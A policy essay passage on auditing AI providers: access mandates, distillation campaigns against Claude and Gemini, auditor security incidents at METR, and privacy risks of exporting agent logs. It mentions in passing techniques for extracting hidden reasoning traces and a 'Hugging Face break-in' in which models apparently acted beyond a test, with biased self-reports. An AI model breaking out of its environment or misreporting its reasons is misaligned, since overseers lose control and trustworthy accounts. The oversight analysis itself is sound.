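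*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes the role of notified bodies, independent organisations that EU countries designate to check whether certain high-risk systems comply with the Act. They examine documentation and development procedures, and may test the system. The provider generally chooses the notified body. Most listed high-risk uses outside biometrics need only the provider's own assessment, and the claims agent probably needs neither kind of assessment.

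### What US state laws require and omit

Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires developers to hire an independent auditor or give one access to their models. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Developers write the public documents themselves, and California lets them redact trade secrets and security details if they explain the redactions. California also requires developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

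The Hugging Face break-in was an important incident, but Goyal and colleagues note that it did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty, because the law defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from what a model does outside an evaluation. The break-in began during a test and injured nobody. A shorter reporting deadline would not have helped, because the developer did not have to report the break-in at all.

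Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under such a requirement, a developer can't simply stop inviting outsiders, but the requirement doesn't by itself make those outsiders independent. If developers select and pay their auditors, as companies commonly do in financial auditing, the auditors will have a reason to please them. A regulator could reduce that problem by assigning auditors from an approved list and collecting their fees through a common fund.

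An annual audit can check whether a company followed its written security policy over the past year, but it can't prevent a model that appears in February from causing trouble in March.

More audit laws may follow. *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable* (Whitford, 2026) reported that state and federal lawmakers were proposing third-party auditors. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House in July 2026, would add federal audit requirements.

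Legislating is difficult because nobody has agreed what a safety auditor should check. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of losing control over AI is too young for ordinary audits. Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that an auditor could verify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and that evaluators try to verify or falsify them in public reports. This would give auditors something definite to test, but developers would still need to make claims worth testing. For example, an auditor could truthfully confirm that a company ran its planned tests even if those tests were useless.

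An auditor's right to publish evidence matters as much as its right to see it, because when methods are unsettled, other researchers need to examine how the auditor reached its verdict. A certificate alone doesn't let them do this.

### Why equal access suits competitors better than auditors

When competition law opens a closed system, it usually requires equal terms for competitors. The Digital Markets Act does this for rival developers, and Senator Warner's bill would do it for competing agents. Equal treatment works in these cases because the harm comes from a platform favouring its own service.

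Equal access does not help an auditor if that access is too limited for the audit. A provider required to give all applicants the same access would have good reason to choose a level that was safe for the least careful of them, probably black-box access through an API. That would be enough for many bias audits, but an auditor looking for swapped answers could do no better than guess. A rival could also pose as an auditor to learn how the model works.

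Deep access also takes staff time and supervision, so a provider can't offer it to hundreds of groups at once. Attackers can target even an established evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and in May probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information.

Selective access avoids these problems but makes auditors somewhat less independent, and the access can be very limited. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude should not count as an audit. METR lacked the access for a proper evaluation, worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Its present terms are much better, but they depend on agreements that companies can decline to renew.

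Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR still can't restrain the company because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. That comparison overstates the evaluators' current independence, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

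Anthropic holds that an evaluator should own no shares in the company it evaluates. It has engaged METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Using several evaluators limits the influence of any one that is friendly to the company. But the company still chooses all of them, and even an evaluator that takes no money could lose the access its work depends on. METR's disagreement over the warning threshold is evidence that an invited evaluator can contradict its host, though one case is a weak basis for judging how often evaluators hold back.

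A mandate could take the decision about who qualifies away from the provider. An AI law could follow the Digital Services Act and have a regulator vet applicants for deep access. The regulator could then appoint a small number of auditors with secure facilities, fixed terms and a right to publish that the provider could challenge only before the regulator. Other researchers could have wide black-box access, with large query allowances and permission to test safeguards.

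Goyal and colleagues' results suggest dividing the work between outside testers and an appointed auditor. University and consumer groups could submit thousands of trial claims to the claims agent and compare its refusals by district, age or type of damage. If their results differed from what real claimants experienced, the auditor could check whether the provider had given the testers a different model or answers from another source.

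## Could mandated access be used to copy or misuse models?

A consumer group might collect thousands of the claims agent's answers to test it for bias, and a rival could train its own agent on the same answers. This copying, known as distillation, doesn't require the model's weights, and several AI companies say rivals have done it on a huge scale. These companies now hide much of their models' reasoning to prevent distillation, which also hides it from overseers.

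### Why copiers want the reasoning

In distillation, a developer trains a weaker "student" model to reproduce a stronger "teacher" model's answers to a set of questions. Providers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about rivals who secretly distill a provider's model in violation of its terms.

A reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working out an answer, is more useful than the answer itself to someone copying the model. If the claims agent's answer is "refuse, gradual damage", a student model trained on that answer gets only one decision and might wrongly learn that any photograph of a brown stain means a refusal. A trace of several hundred words also shows which clause the agent looked up, what it could and couldn't tell from the photograph, and where it corrected itself. Those steps are useful for other claims and other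 kinds of work.

Anthropic (2026) argues that captured reasoning improves a copy well beyond the tasks the copier chose. It reports from its own experiments that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects. The copy does not inherit the original model's safeguards.

### What the providers have disclosed

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its reply) with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

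Anthropic attributed the campaigns by comparing internet addresses, technical details of the requests and the infrastructure behind them. In some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Some request data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

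Anthropic's September report gave much larger numbers.

| Company accused | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Accounts mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | More than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in one reseller's network |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | No figure |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 |
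| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

In June, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) had reported a far lower figure for Alibaba. The increase could reflect more copying, better detection or both. Anthropic also accused SenseTime of buying transcripts from intermediaries that had logged their users' conversations with Claude.

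In one of the September accusations, Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own. Moonshot allegedly did this with almost 300,000 requests in ten days. If so, an insurer whose agent ran on Moonshot's Kimi model could have had some claims decided by Claude while its log named Kimi, and an auditor testing Kimi might have been measuring Claude instead.

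Google and OpenAI have made similar complaints. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time. The report blames companies and researchers around the world, not only in China. In a February memo, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get around its defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes the memo as linking the activity to accounts associated with DeepSeek employees.

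These companies have a commercial interest in the claim. Anthropic uses it to argue for export controls on advanced chips, which would hold back the same rivals. Google calls distillation a form of intellectual property theft but accepts that it doesn't usually put ordinary users at risk. Lichtenberg (2026) places Anthropic's accusations in a long-running debate over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The counts also come from logs that only the providers hold, so outsiders can't check them.

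The US government supports the accusation. In September, a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms, five of which Anthropic had also accused, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024. The agencies also have a stake, since they describe the copying as a threat to US technological leadership. Still, it is hard to believe that all these accounts are wrong about large-scale copying. It is much less certain how much the copying helped these firms. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the number of exchanges a crude measure of impact and points out that a teacher's outputs sometimes make the student worse.

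### The reasoning that overseers also want

Providers have responded by restricting what customers can see. Google normally gives users a summary of Gemini's reasoning. Anthropic also summarises Claude's reasoning, and sends API customers a coded reference to the full text, which stays on Anthropic's systems.

For an auditor, a summary is a poor substitute for the full trace. Suppose the claims agent considered the clause on sudden damage but dismissed it because the photograph was dark. A summary that reads "the damage appears gradual" would leave out that mistake. The full trace may also be an incomplete account, since a model's stated reasons can be biased, as Anthropic found when it investigated its own models' break-ins. But the auditor could at least compare the trace with the photograph.

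Exporting the reasoning in encrypted form would be a compromise, but encryption has already failed to protect it once. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* showed that outsiders could recover hidden reasoning from encrypted blocks issued by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The three companies have since fixed the flaw, according to coverage quoted in a reader comment on *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026), but logs that people shared publicly before the fix may still be at risk. A mandate that spread encrypted reasoning across thousands of customers' computers would expose all of it to the next such flaw.

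A safer rule would keep the reasoning with the provider and export only a cryptographic fingerprint of it. If a dispute arose, an auditor could read the full text on the provider's premises and check it against the fingerprint the insurer had received earlier. A thief who stole the insurer's log would get nothing to train a model on. The law would also have to require the provider to keep the full text in case of a dispute.

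Tool calls and final answers have some value to copiers, as SenseTime's alleged purchases suggest, but they need less protection. A customer that runs its own software already has them, so exporting them again adds little to what a dishonest customer could sell.

### An auditor's sample beside a copier's haul

The table below compares the size of some audits with some of the alleged copying campaigns.

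| Activity | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Estimating bias, in Goyal and colleagues' simulation | Up to 100 |
| Training a lie detector, in the same simulation | Up to 3,000 |
| Outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in | Perhaps 145,000 |
| Campaign that Google detected | Over 100,000 |
| DeepSeek's campaign, as Anthropic described it in February | Over 150,000 |
| Alibaba's campaign | Over 151 million |

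The figure for the Hugging Face investigation is a rough estimate. The researchers had about 1,300 transcripts, and the coding sessions in SWE-chat averaged about 110 tool calls each. If the hacking agents' transcripts were about as long and each tool call counts as one exchange, the total is about 145,000 exchanges.

An audit of the claims agent would probably be far too small to interest a copier. Its three thousand exchanges are 2 percent of DeepSeek's total in February and 0.002 percent of Alibaba's. An investigation of long agent transcripts might interest one, because it can match the smaller campaigns in size and includes raw reasoning that the copiers had to work to extract. Nobody has published the minimum a copier needs, but Anthropic says its own experiments produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected.

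What an auditor's account could collect also matters, because a thief won't stop at the auditor's sample.

### How thieves used an auditor's key

In August 2026, METR gave details of its two security incidents. In March, one of its researchers was running agents on a personal cloud server behind a login page. A flaw in the software, which the researcher had built largely with AI, silently disabled the login. An attacker found the server, asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits.

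The key worked only for models that anyone could buy, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use large amounts of computing and produce odd error messages. The model's developer had donated the credits, so METR received no bill that might have alerted it, and at the time it could not set a spending limit on that kind of key.

METR hasn't said what the attacker did with the credits, but the credits could have paid for a lot of copying. At $1.86 per million tokens, the average price of closed models on OpenRouter in mid-2025, $600,000 buys about 320 billion tokens. At ten times that price, it still buys 32 billion. For comparison, the US agencies measured the Chinese firms' extraction in "billions".

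The second incident came closer to sensitive material. In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models searched METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick its staff into revealing passwords. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that could expose unpublished results, and staff had mistakenly loaded data from sensitive models into the viewer's database. METR classes private models' outputs and hidden reasoning as sensitive. An independent researcher reported the bug, and METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered it or reached any non-public data.

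That conclusion comes from METR, which depends on AI companies' trust. METR let several of these companies read the disclosure before publication and made minor wording changes after their feedback. But it also volunteered embarrassing details, including that it had taken the faulty service offline and then restored it without noticing the bug. An outside security firm confirmed its findings about the March theft.

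The incidents show that a serious, well-regarded auditor can lose a key and misplace sensitive data within a few months, but not that auditors are a bigger danger than customers. Anthropic says people who copy models often use API keys stolen from ordinary companies, and none of the distillation campaigns it describes began with an auditor.

### Models reserved for selected partners

Anthropic does not offer Claude Mythos 5 or its predecessor, Mythos Preview, to the general public. In its September report, it said it had seen no attempt to distill either model. All the campaigns it detected targeted publicly available models. This suggests that restricting access helps prevent copying, although copiers may have found the public models good enough.

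A provider may also restrict a model because it could be misused. A model that is very good at finding software flaws can help a hospital repair its systems or help a criminal break into them. By limiting access to a small group of known partners, the provider can check who is using the model and give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model.

Copiers also look for the models that are easiest to copy. According to Anthropic, Zhipu tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking abilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another US company's leading model because it considered their safeguards weaker. Auditors sometimes need versions with no safeguards at all to measure what a model could do, and those versions would be an obvious target for copiers.

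A duty to give every applicant equal access would defeat the purpose of a restricted release. The provider could open the model to everyone, weaken it for everyone, or withdraw it and use it only internally. Withdrawal would be bad for oversight because the most capable model would have no outside users who might notice a fault.

If the provider alone chooses its partners, it can pick friendly companies and exclude critics. A law could require the provider to publish its conditions and give access on equal terms to everyone who meets them. The law could also reserve a place for an auditor chosen by the regulator. A rival that failed the security conditions would have no right to access, and the provider couldn't turn away a qualified auditor because of an unwelcome report.

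### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Bulk copying requires many queries, so the simplest protection is a cap on queries and spending. If the insurer's auditor plans to submit 5,000 trial claims, its access key could stop working after 6,000. A cap would have ended the theft from METR much sooner, and METR has since added spending alerts where it can. A mandate should require providers to offer caps on auditors' keys.

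Caps on requests don't stop a patient attacker from using a small allowance to look for weaknesses. Anthropic describes one company that sent about 12,000 requests to find out which techniques would reveal Claude's reasoning, then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. Providers therefore also need to monitor the requests sent from auditors' accounts.

Monitoring can interfere with the audit, however. Anthropic looks for large volumes of repetitive prompts on a narrow subject, and 5,000 nearly identical burst-pipe claims would fit that description. Google says some of its defences can make a model trained on Gemini's outputs perform worse. If those defences change the answers, an auditor mistaken for a copier would be testing answers that customers never see. Anthropic has also stopped new API accounts from altering the messages before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. That blocks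 a common copying technique, but it may also prevent an auditor from replaying a run with one fact changed, a method Anthropic used with Mythos 5. Auditors would need registered accounts that are exempt from these defences but still subject to usage caps and logging.

The defences seem to work fairly well. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that they cut the data copiers obtain by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the same of reasoning tokens in particular. If Alibaba's campaign had shrunk by the same proportion, it would still have collected 1.5 million to 15 million exchanges, far more than most audits need.

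Outside reviewers should read models' raw reasoning on site, as they did at OpenAI, where they saw unredacted transcripts but the company controlled what they could publish. That was only one investigation, so it can't establish how often on-site reviewers leak.

A secure computing environment would suit audits that need totals more than individual texts. The auditor would send its analysis software to a locked-down computer that held the records, and staff would check the results before releasing them. The insurer's auditor could learn the refusal rate for each district without taking away any transcripts. National statistics offices have long let researchers work with confidential records this way. METR's experience offers some indirect evidence for AI audits. Its internal barriers meant that the key stolen in March gave access to nothing sensitive, but they failed in May when staff put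 data in the wrong place. A secure environment therefore has to check the data placed in it as well as the results it releases.

Vetting is meant to keep impostors out. Anthropic said in February that people copying its models most often set up fraudulent accounts through its programmes for education, security research and startups, and it has since tightened identity checks in those programmes. A mandate that gave "researchers" special access would attract the same people. A regulator could check applicants' identity, funding and links to AI developers, and have a security firm test their systems. Certification alone isn't enough. METR's earlier controls had helped it earn a recognised security certification, but a researcher still put a key on a personal server.

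Liability for leaks has the least evidence to support it. Fines or damages would discourage auditors from selling transcripts or handling them carelessly, but a small nonprofit could not compensate a provider for losing its most valuable secrets. If liability were unlimited, probably only large consulting firms would take the work. Auditors might also keep quiet about near misses like METR's. Capping damages for honest mistakes, requiring insurance and reducing penalties for prompt disclosure would lessen both problems. Deliberate theft should remain a crime, and damages for it should not be capped.

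### When to accept a security refusal, and who should decide

A provider has a sound reason to refuse access when the material would give a thief something they couldn't buy and no safer form of access would let the auditor answer their question. It could reasonably refuse to export the raw reasoning from a million claims, or to put a version of the model without safeguards on an auditor's own server. It would have a much weaker case for withholding which model version was used, the clause the agent requested or the name of the person who approved a refusal. None of these would help anyone build a copy, although some would raise the usual privacy questions about personal data.

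Another warning sign is that the provider already shares similar material with outsiders it chose. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI (2026) brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to validate its understanding of what its models had done inside its own network. A company that does this can fairly object that it hasn't vetted a particular auditor, but it can't credibly argue that no outsider should see such records.

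The provider understands the security risks best, but it also gains if refusing access hides a fault or keeps out a competitor. An auditor has the opposite bias, because it wants the data and wouldn't suffer most of the harm from a leak. A regulator should therefore decide whether to grant access, and do so by a deadline, as national coordinators do under the Digital Services Act. The provider would have to identify the material it wants to withhold, explain how someone could misuse it and propose a safer way to answer the auditor's question. If the regulator lacked technical expertise, it could ask security agencies about likely attackers. It shouldn't leave the decision to them, because an agency concerned with national technological leadership may put a domestic provider's secrets ahead of an audit.

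In an emergency, such as when a stolen key is in use, a provider has to be able to block access within minutes, without waiting for a regulator. It should then have to report the suspension and restore access once the auditor has fixed the problem. Otherwise, it could use one researcher's carelessness as an excuse to end an unwelcome audit.

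## Would moving logs put users and customers at risk?

A leaked log can hurt the insurer, its staff and the householder with the burst pipe, whereas copying a model mainly hurts its provider. Every export creates another copy that someone could steal, request under a false name or demand through a court. All three have already happened with other kinds of digital records.

### What a log holds besides the agent's actions

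The claims agent's log contains the householder's bank details and photographs, and might also record that she was in hospital when the pipe burst. It includes her plumber's invoice, which has his phone number on it, and may include a neighbour's statement about the water coming through the ceiling. The plumber and the neighbour never agreed to deal with an AI agent, and nobody would ask them before exporting the log.

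The log can also hold the insurer's secrets. The agent's instructions might include the signs of fraud it looks for, or the sum below which it pays without further checks, and either could help a dishonest claimant. Tool calls sometimes contain credentials, such as the key the agent uses to order payments.

People tell general chatbots even more. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) described users who draft intimate letters, ask about their immigration status, develop trading strategies or carry out journalistic investigations. It pointed out that the New York Times had itself claimed reporters' privilege over logs from a tool called ChatExplorer.

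Removing names doesn't always make such records anonymous. In 2006 AOL published the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. A claims log would be at least as easy to trace, since a date, a postcode and a photograph of a kitchen could identify a household.

### False requests for someone else's file

A thief can get a file by pretending to be the person it describes. Pavur and Knerr (2019) tested this with the GDPR's right of access in *GDPArrrrr*, with Knerr as the consenting victim. Using a fake email account, they sent requests in her name to about 150 organisations, starting with only details a stranger could find or guess, such as her phone number. They mentioned the one-month legal deadline, hinted at a data breach, and offered identity documents only through a secure online portal, which many smaller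 companies don't have.

Slightly more than half of the organisations held data about her. About a quarter of those sent sensitive information without checking who was asking. Another 15 percent asked for a kind of proof Pavur and Knerr thought a thief could easily steal or forge. Around 40 percent asked for something their imaginary thief couldn't supply, most often a login or an email from the address on file. Three percent misread the request and deleted her account.

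The replies contained more than 60 pieces of personal information, including her full US Social Security number. Together they revealed ten digits of her payment card number. One security company sent passwords from old leaks, which still worked on at least ten of her accounts, including one at an online bank. Some organisations asked for good proof of identity but accepted weaker proof when pressed. A British rail company initially wanted a copy of her passport, then accepted a postmarked envelope.

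The percentages are rough, because the test had one victim and no strict method for choosing organisations. But a real thief might have forged passports or broken into email accounts, which Pavur and Knerr did not do. Other researchers' success rates ranged from 15 of 55 organisations to 10 of 14, according to the review *SoK* (2023). Even a good identity check doesn't protect the file in transit. *GDPR* (2020), a study of access requests to websites, found that some organisations with very good identity checks then sent the data by insecure email.

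The insurer would be fairly safe from this trick because it would export its own logs from a signed-in account. Householders asking for their case records would be more exposed. Pavur and Knerr argue that the law encourages carelessness, since a company may fear a fine for refusing a genuine request more than the consequences of answering a false one. A deadline adds to the pressure, and California's lapsed AB 2169 set a much shorter one than the GDPR does.

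### What thieves took with a chatbot's keys

Continuous transfer gives attackers another target, because the recipient holds a working key to the customer's data. Companies put Salesloft's Drift chatbot on their websites and connected it to Salesforce, where many kept customer records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one service use another without a password. Hackers broke into Salesloft and stole the tokens.

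Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the thefts for Google in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between 8 and 18 August 2025, the hackers exported large volumes of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. CyberScoop quotes Larsen as saying that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. The tokens gave the hackers the access that customers had granted to Drift, so they did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core software.

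One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare (2025), published a timeline. The hackers first entered its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days studying it. On 17 August they copied the text of its customer support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare never asked customers to put passwords or keys in support requests, but some had. Its staff also found 104 of Cloudflare's own API tokens in the stolen text, replaced them all, and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

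Salesloft cut off Drift's access to Salesforce on 20 August. This stopped further theft through that route but couldn't recover the data already stolen. Cloudflare didn't learn it was a victim until 23 August, and notified affected customers on 2 September, 16 days after the theft.

A firm that audits twenty insurers would hold twenty such keys, so one break-in could expose the claims of all twenty. The support cases are a good comparison for agent logs because both contain free text that nobody has checked for secrets. But logs also helped the victims. After the hackers deleted the record of their export job, Cloudflare reconstructed the attack from the logs that remained.

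### Twenty million conversations for the New York Times

Even a company that keeps its logs secure may have to hand them to an opponent in court. The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted ChatGPT logs to see how often it reproduced their articles. They first proposed a sample of more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million, and then accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million. According to Anderson Kill's *Special Edition* (2025), the sample covers December 2022 to November 2024.

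The two sides then disagreed about how much of the sample OpenAI had to hand over. The news organisations had estimated that between 0.001 and 0.006 percent of conversations would relate to their articles, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million. OpenAI offered to find those conversations with search terms and hand over only those. It argued that the rest were the private conversations of people who had nothing to do with the case, and that removing names could not fully protect them. It cited an earlier lawsuit over the weight-loss app Noom, in which a judge had limited disclosure to relevant chats.

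Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample in November 2025, and District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her decision on 5 January 2026. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) explains the judges' reasoning. Conversations that didn't copy any articles could still matter to OpenAI's defence that it used the articles fairly. Wang relied on three protections for users: the sample was a tiny share of OpenAI's tens of billions of logs, OpenAI would remove identifying details, and an existing protective order governed how the parties could use the evidence. Stein added that users had given OpenAI their conversations voluntarily, unlike the people wiretapped in a case OpenAI cited. He also found no rule requiring the court to choose the least burdensome method.

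OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but it had a serious drawback as a way to check the company. Data Privacy and Security Insider notes that when one party controls the search tools and the rules for a match, its opponent can't check whether the results are complete. The insurer's provider would create the same problem if it offered to search for wrongful refusals itself. For example, a search for "burst pipe" would miss a householder who wrote that water was pouring through the ceiling.

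In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). The logs date from before OpenAI installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating protected text. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered.

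In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI for withholding and destroying evidence, as ABC News' *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026) reports. They allege that OpenAI had held two anonymised samples, of about 10 million and 78 million conversations, since before the lawsuit, and had already searched them for copied text while telling the court that such searches were extremely difficult. They also say that OpenAI made about 19 billion automatic redactions in the 20 million conversations, an average of 950 per conversation, which left them almost useless for analysis. OpenAI calls the accusations "blatantly false", according to World IP Review's *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*, and says the news organisations want private conversations that are irrelevant to the case.

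These are one side's allegations. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that in November the two sides were still waiting for a ruling on whether the judge could decide the copyright claims without a trial.

Under a portability mandate, more parties would hold copies of the logs, so litigants could request them from more places. The householder might benefit, because she could sue the insurer and ask for its copy without involving a provider she has never heard of. But her opponent in an unrelated case, such as her divorce, might ask for the same log.

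Leaving logs with the provider doesn't guarantee privacy either. Two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that reviewers at outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). No court has tested that claim yet, but a provider's contractors can also leak logs.

### The argument over California's AB 2169

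Opponents of AB 2169 raised several of these dangers. Reason Foundation's *California Assembly Bill 2169 would mandate data sharing* (2026), testimony from a free-market think tank, argues that a company can no longer protect data once someone else has them. The bill required recipients to take "reasonable steps" to meet integrity standards but neither defined those standards nor limited what recipients could do with the data. It also gave platforms no way to limit the number of requests or charge for them, so a data harvester could have made unlimited requests for free.

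The Reason Foundation was particularly worried about AI data, because the bill covered a model's inferences as well as what users typed. It argued that these records are often more sensitive than a social media export and more likely to contain information about other people. Those people would have no relationship with the recipient and no way to opt out.

The bill's sponsor wanted to give users more power to control and delete their data, a goal the Reason Foundation shares. A more practical argument for portability is that people already move their data in dangerous ways. The Data Transfer Initiative, which takes no position on regulation, warns that users are giving AI agents such as OpenClaw their local files and account credentials. An agent with a copy of someone's past conversations can learn their preferences without being able to log in as them. Open banking replaced bank password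 sharing for much the same reason.

The objections to unlimited requests and unlimited use are sound, but legislators could meet them with a few extra clauses. The broader objection, that a company loses control of data sent through an interface, applies equally to files that users download and pass on under California's existing data right, which the Reason Foundation prefers. A live interface is riskier mainly because new data keep flowing after the user has forgotten about it. Permissions that expire unless renewed would remove much of that risk.

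### What each safeguard costs an auditor

Most safeguards work by withholding something, and the auditor may need what they withhold.

| Safeguard | Main risk it reduces | What the auditor may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | False requests | Files of people who lack the right proof or give up |
| Narrow permissions that expire | Theft of a recipient's keys | Events outside the permitted dates or fields |
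| Register of approved recipients | Careless or dishonest recipients | Help from small specialists that can't afford to qualify |
| Redaction | Exposure through theft or a court order | Facts needed to judge a decision or link two records |
| Analysis where the data already are | Extra copies | Certainty that the provider supplied every record |

A company can easily check a requester's identity by asking them to log in or to send an email from their registered address, and either check would have defeated Pavur and Knerr's method. For people with no account, Pavur and Knerr suggest a government service that confirms an identity with a yes or no, so that nobody has to send a passport to a retailer. They also want regulators to promise not to punish a company that refuses a suspicious request in good faith. That promise would need limits, because an insurer could call any inconvenient request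 suspicious. Strict checks can also obstruct groups such as Worker Info Exchange, which requested Uber's records on behalf of hundreds of drivers. A company that receives hundreds of similar letters from one sender has reason to be wary, so a mandate should give people a standard way to authorise a representative.

**Narrow permissions.** After the Drift theft, Cloudflare advised companies to give each outside application only the access it needs and to restrict the internet addresses from which it can connect. The insurer's auditor could have a key that reads only claims logs, works only from the auditor's own computers and expires at the end of the audit. If the key also covered only March's records, the auditor could miss a fault that began in February. To avoid this, the auditor could first see monthly totals for the whole year and then request full records for the months that look odd.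 Limiting the speed of exports would also help, because it would leave more time to interrupt a theft.

The Data Transfer Initiative has been piloting a trust registry that vets companies before they receive personal data directly from another service. The vetting covers whether a company will store the data securely, whether it might abuse them, and whether the consent it obtains reflects what it will actually do. The pilot was almost over in March 2026. A registry spares each provider from investigating every applicant and makes it harder to reject one on a pretext. But it can't guarantee that an approved company will stay secure; Salesforce listed Drift on its app marketplace until the theft.

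**Redaction.** An auditor of the claims agent rarely needs a householder's name but does need to know when two entries concern the same person. Replacing each name with a consistent code keeps that link, which would be lost if the names were blacked out. Photographs are harder to redact, because the ceiling stain that identifies the kitchen is also the evidence of damage. The sensible default is to export the structured fields, such as the clause, the model version, the decision and the approval, and to withhold free text and images. The auditor could then count refusals under the gradual-damage exclusion, but to tell which were wrong it would have to view a random sample of complete files at the insurer's or the provider's office. There it could also check whether the redaction software had removed too much, which is the kind of dispute that the news organisations and OpenAI are now having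 in court.

**Analysis in place.** A secure computing environment avoids both the extra copy and the standing key. Unlike in OpenAI's search-term proposal, the auditor writes the analysis, but the provider still decides which records to load. If the news organisations are right about the two samples, OpenAI left 88 million conversations out of the discussion for almost two years, and analysing the other 20 million would not have revealed them. The auditor would still need the mailing system's count of refusal letters to check whether any records were missing.

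### The risk of keeping no copy

If the only full record of an insurer's hosted agent stays with the provider, the insurer doesn't have to protect a second copy, but it loses the evidence when the provider's retention period ends. A householder who sues two years after a refusal may find that neither company can show what the agent read.

The provider may also keep a record in a form that is hard to use. OpenAI told the court that it compresses older conversations and moves them to offline storage, where it can search only a few details such as the date. It would have had to unpack billions of conversations to find every one that mentions the New York Times. The news organisations also could not rely on the logs surviving. Law360 reports that Judge Stein ordered OpenAI in June 2025 to go on preserving them, but the news organisations now accuse it of deleting or compressing billions anyway.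 OpenAI denies destroying evidence. The news organisations have no copy of their own, so they have to ask the court to assume what the missing logs contained.

For a customer, losing the only record is probably a worse risk than a leak. The customer can limit the damage from a leak in advance by storing less, but it has no comparable way to recover a deleted log. To protect itself without storing everything, the insurer could keep the structured fields for every claim, but only cryptographic fingerprints of the photographs and free text. The software should mix a secret random value into each fingerprint, since otherwise a thief could guess short entries and test them until one matched.

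The provider would then have to keep the originals for as long as a claimant can sue. An insurer that doesn't trust the provider to do this could store an encrypted copy with a third party and give the key to someone else, such as a court-approved custodian. Either arrangement would keep sensitive material for years longer than a provider with a 30-day limit would. That seems justified for the claims agent, because a refusal can cost a family thousands of pounds and they may not challenge it quickly. It would be much harder to justify for everyday chatbot conversations, because most users will never need the record and would be better off if the provider deleted it.
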